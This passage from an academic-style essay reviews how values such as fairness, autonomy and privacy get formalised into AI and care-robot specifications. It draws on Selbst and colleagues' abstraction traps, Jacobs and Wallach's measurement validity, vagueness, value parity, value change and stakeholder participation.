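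Three of the traps fit Zave and Jackson's scheme. The framing trap is a missing domain assumption about judges, the portability trap is the use of an argument outside the contexts it covers, and the ripple effect trap is an assumption that the system makes false. Designers could in principle repair all three by modelling more of the world. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element alongside the technical ones, though they accept that including everything would defeat the purpose of abstraction. Fish and Stark doubt that a bigger model is necessarily better, since even the interaction of two people is very hard to model. They would prefer designers to identify the omitted effects that matter to people's values, and either model them or deal with them another way.

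The formalism trap is a problem with the requirement itself, which can leave out part of what fairness means. In US law, an employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. Under the "80% rule" for hiring, a firm that hires 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8. A formula for fairness would cover only this comparison. In court, the employer can still argue that its selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less.

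Selbst and colleagues conclude that mathematics can't capture the full meaning of fairness. This is too strong for procedure, because the defeasible logics used for statutes can represent a presumption, an exception to it and a reply to the exception, although someone still has to decide what "necessary for the business" means. Their point about contestability is harder to answer. People change what counts as discrimination through elections, lawsuits and campaigns, so whoever fixes one definition in code takes a side. Legislators also take a side when they pass a statute, but they vote in public, whereas a company can choose a fairness measure without telling anyone.

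A verifier can't detect solutionism, because it takes a system as its input and can't show that building nothing would be better. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise designers to ask first whether to build anything. Calinescu and colleagues allow a project to end without a robot, but their process starts from a list of the robot's capabilities and doesn't compare the robot with alternatives such as a second night nurse.

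Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and earlier studies, including research showing that judges do not consistently follow risk scores. They don't measure how often designers fall into each trap.

### What makes a proxy a measure

A group that writes rules for a robot has to choose proxies for values. Social scientists face a similar problem when they measure things they can't observe directly, such as social status or how good a teacher is. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' measurement methods to computer systems.

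Every measurement relies on assumptions. The British benefits system Universal Credit, for example, measured claimants' incomes over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system added the payments correctly, but its design relied on the false assumption that each period would contain only one month's wages.

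Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a measure is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar results as long as the thing it measures has not changed. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the model was unreliable. A valid measure captures what it is supposed to. Validity has seven aspects and is always a matter of degree.

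They don't discuss consent, but their questions can be put to *humanAssents*, the home-care robot ALMI's proxy for autonomy:

| Requirement | Question about recorded assent | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would the robot record the same answer if it asked again? | It records "yes" and then "no" from someone who has not changed her mind. |
| Face validity | Do the records look plausible? | An unconscious person counts as withholding assent. |
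| Content validity | Does assent cover everything that autonomy involves? | She had no real alternative, or did not understand the question. |
| Convergent validity | Do the records agree with sound measures of autonomy? | In a private talk the next day, she says she felt unable to refuse. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the records reflect something else? | People with poor hearing "refuse" more often. |
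| Predictive validity | Do the records predict related facts that the robot does not use? | Residents who assented complain about the calls as often as those who did not. |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the records support well-founded ideas about autonomy? | Giving residents more say over their care makes no difference to the records. |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people rely on the records? | Staff coach residents to say yes. |

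Assent has a problem with content validity because people can say yes when they have no real choice, and this can be identified without an experiment. Assent also had a problem with face validity until the designers added a check for whether the person was responsive. Most of the other questions require observing actual residents. Better speech recognition would make the records more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether a "yes" was freely given.

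Agreement with another measure can also mislead. The COMPAS score counts a new arrest as reoffending, so Jacobs and Wallach expect it to agree with other scores that rely on arrests. That agreement would not show whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Similarly, the robot's records might match the residents' signed consent forms because both miss the same pressure from staff.

A proxy can be useful without capturing all of autonomy. Asking someone lying on the floor whether she wants help is a reasonable way to decide whether to make one phone call, but her answer would be poor evidence that she accepts a year of camera monitoring. Designers can write this limit into the specification by allowing *humanAssents* only in rules about calls.

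*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' work, linking random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. The distinction matters for formal rules because people now use language models to help write them. Having a model label the same documents several times, as Thornton and colleagues did, can reveal random errors but not an error that the model makes every time.

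Jacobs and Wallach also argue that some disputes about measures are really disputes about values. In the COMPAS case, equal precision and equal error rates expressed different ideas of fairness. They object that the mathematical debate concealed the choice between these ideas from the people it affected most.

But the mathematics also helped to reveal that a court usually has to choose between the two demands. Before Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, proved the conflict, a court could have asked for both without realising that they were at odds. Fish and Stark count this among the benefits of formal models, which can highlight legitimate disagreements about what an abstract concept means. However, the proof is of little use to defendants unless someone explains it in ordinary language.

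### Vague boundaries

People who agree on what a value means may still not know where it stops applying. Few residents would call a robot intrusive for looking into a bedroom once a night, but nearly all would if it looked in sixty times. No single extra visit seems to make the difference, yet a rule for the robot needs a number. Philosophers call this problem of unclear boundaries the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for "heap", because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

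Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three accounts of vagueness and link each to a kind of feedback that designers might seek:

- **Epistemicism** holds that a sharp boundary exists but that people may not know where it is. This view suits designers who try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. In the care home, they would have to watch residents closely to find out how much watching the residents mind.
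- **Ontic incomparabilism** holds that the world itself does not settle where the boundary lies, and that no single scheme can capture all human values. The matching feedback is refusal, in which people reject a system as unsuitable. But refusal alone does not show what should replace it.
- **Semantic indeterminism** holds that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. The matching feedback concerns whether outcomes are equitable across groups. This leaves open whose usage counts if staff call six visits attentive and residents call them intrusive.

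More elaborate formulas don't remove the problem. A designer could rate six visits as intrusive to degree 0.6, but someone would still have to choose the curve that gives this figure and the degree at which the robot must stop. Using a probability distribution over possible boundaries assumes that a boundary exists. Dobbe and colleagues add that formal systems can never cover everything and tend to settle questions at the start that people should keep working out as the system develops.

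Their links between philosophy and engineering are weak, though. Someone could believe in a sharp boundary and still think that residents should decide how often the robot visits. A precise rule can also be useful when the concept behind it is vague. Speed limits work because people know that an authority chose the number and can change it, even though nobody thinks that driving at 50 km/h is safe and at 51 km/h dangerous. "At most four visits a night" can work in the same way if nobody presents it as a discovery about privacy.

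### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has studied choices in which neither option is better and yet the two aren't equally good. A resident choosing between a room with a robot, which is safer, and a room without one, which is more private, might find neither better. If the rooms were equally good, taking £1 off the rent of the first should make it the better choice. If she still finds neither better, they can't be equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", and considers parity a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

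A single score can't represent this. If neither room has a higher score, their scores are equal, and any improvement to one room puts it ahead. A range of weights does better. Give the room with the robot 7 for safety and 3 for privacy, and the other room 3 and 7. If *w* is the weight of safety and 1 − *w* the weight of privacy, the totals are:

room with the robot = 3 + 4*w*

room without = 7 − 4*w*

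Suppose the resident considers every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. The room with the robot scores higher if *w* is above 0.5 and lower if it is below, so the range doesn't settle the choice. Adding 0.1 to that room's total for the lower rent moves the threshold only to 0.4875, which is still inside the range. A program can detect this and leave the choice to the resident. But it can't tell whether the options are on a par or she just hasn't made up her mind, because either would produce a range that doesn't settle the choice.

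Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from one person to many stakeholders, which makes hard choices political. This extension risks confusing parity with disagreement. If the nurse firmly prefers the robot and the resident firmly prefers privacy, neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. They need a fair way to settle the dispute, and thinking harder about the options may not help.

### Channels for dissent

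Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers let stakeholders give feedback at four stages, each of which has its own dilemma. When people define the problem, they have to include enough points of view and still reach a decision. When they choose what the model will represent, they can leave out something important or represent it badly. When they tune the system, they have to check both that it meets its specification and that it works well in its real setting. (Dobbe and colleagues call these checks verification and validation, as is usual, but swap the customary questions, "Was the system built right?" and "Was the right system built?")

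Once people are using the system, the dilemma is between exit, being able to stop using it, and voice, being able to get it changed. A care home resident may be able to exit only by moving out, so she depends heavily on voice.

These channels have to allow dissent, which Dobbe and colleagues define as feedback that challenges the basis of the specification. A form that asks residents to rate the robot's visits from 1 to 5 gives them no way to say they don't want it in their rooms at all. If dissent persists while developers are deciding what to model, they should still have the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and do not test it on a real system.

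### Values that change after deployment

Selbst and colleagues warn that "Code calcifies" while ideas of fairness keep changing. In his work on design for value change, van de Poel distinguishes several forms of such change. A new value may emerge, or an existing one may become relevant to a technology for the first time. People may also change their priorities, their understanding of a value, or the norms and design requirements they derive from it.

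Residents might accept a robot's camera because the robot deletes its recordings after a day, which protects privacy in the sense of secrecy. A year later, after several disputes about how someone fell, they want to decide for themselves which recordings to keep, so they now think of privacy as control. The robot still deletes everything on time, the proofs remain valid, and the runtime monitors detect no violations. Monitors can check the system and some of the domain assumptions, but nothing in the formula D, S ⊢ R tests whether people still want R.

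The work needed to update a specification depends on what has changed. If residents want a refusal to count for two minutes instead of one, someone can edit a number and run the conflict checks again. If they want control over recordings, the robot needs new functions and rules, and perhaps a screen for reviewing the footage. Van de Poel suggests making systems adaptable, flexible or robust enough to cope with such changes.

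Prose policies go out of date too, and a formal specification can make it easier to find every rule that serves a particular value. Selbst and colleagues themselves ask designers to keep value judgements visible so that others can see how to rework the system when society changes.

A specification that is hard to change can also be useful. Selbst and colleagues imagine a community that adopts a risk score to keep people out of jail, and a newly elected government that wants to use it to detain them. If officials could change the specification only through a public procedure, they would at least have to defend the new purpose openly.

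### Who writes the rules and who can challenge them

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) asks how each field of AI research reaches agreement, whom it includes, and what it does when a specification proves inadequate. In the trials of formal norms, experts have made most of the decisions, even about what should happen when a patient withdraws consent. Potential users and carers helped define ALMI's tasks, which is different from approving the final rules.

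Selbst and colleagues explain why this matters with an idea from the sociology of technology. Different groups want a new technology to solve different problems, and the debate tends to end when an influential group considers its problem solved. A company that sells risk scores may want everyone to accept its definition of fairness, while defendants have little say.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, measured some effects of wider participation. The researchers worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh to decide which organisations should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build models of their own preferences, and the models voted on their behalf. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues reported fairer procedures and outcomes. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the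 method also evaluated it. Participants shared the aim of getting food to people in need, which may have made agreement easier than it would be between defendants and prosecutors.

Participation in the design doesn't help someone who later wants to challenge a particular decision. For risk scores, Selbst and colleagues suggest an interpretable model and a formal process in which a defence lawyer can dispute errors in the data or point to the client's individual circumstances.

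Formal rules can help with such challenges by separating complaints that would be hard to tell apart under a general principle. A resident who objects to a call might mean that the robot misheard her, that it broke its rule, or that the rule is wrong. An audio recording could settle whether it misheard her, and a log of its actions could show whether it broke the rule. If the rule is wrong, she needs someone with the power to change it.

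Fish and Stark want the people affected by a system to represent their own interests in its design, and they point out that modellers always take part in the contest over values themselves. They also warn that designers can call a system fair by redefining fairness as whatever the system does. Teams should therefore write down their goals before building anything and test the system against those goals later.

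Their advice on omissions could be followed by publishing a list of them with the rules. One entry might read: "These rules do not detect whether a resident agrees under pressure. Someone from outside the home will ask each resident about this privately every month." The entry doesn't strengthen the proof, but it shows readers what the proof doesn't cover and makes someone responsible for that gap.

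Fish and Stark had not yet tried their method in pilot projects. They also concede that formal definitions of fairness draw on a narrow range of philosophy, mainly ideas about welfare, equal opportunity and what people deserve. They leave open whether mathematics can represent relational equality, which concerns people's equal standing in society. A care home could pass every statistical test of equal treatment while its staff discuss a resident in front of her as if she weren't there.
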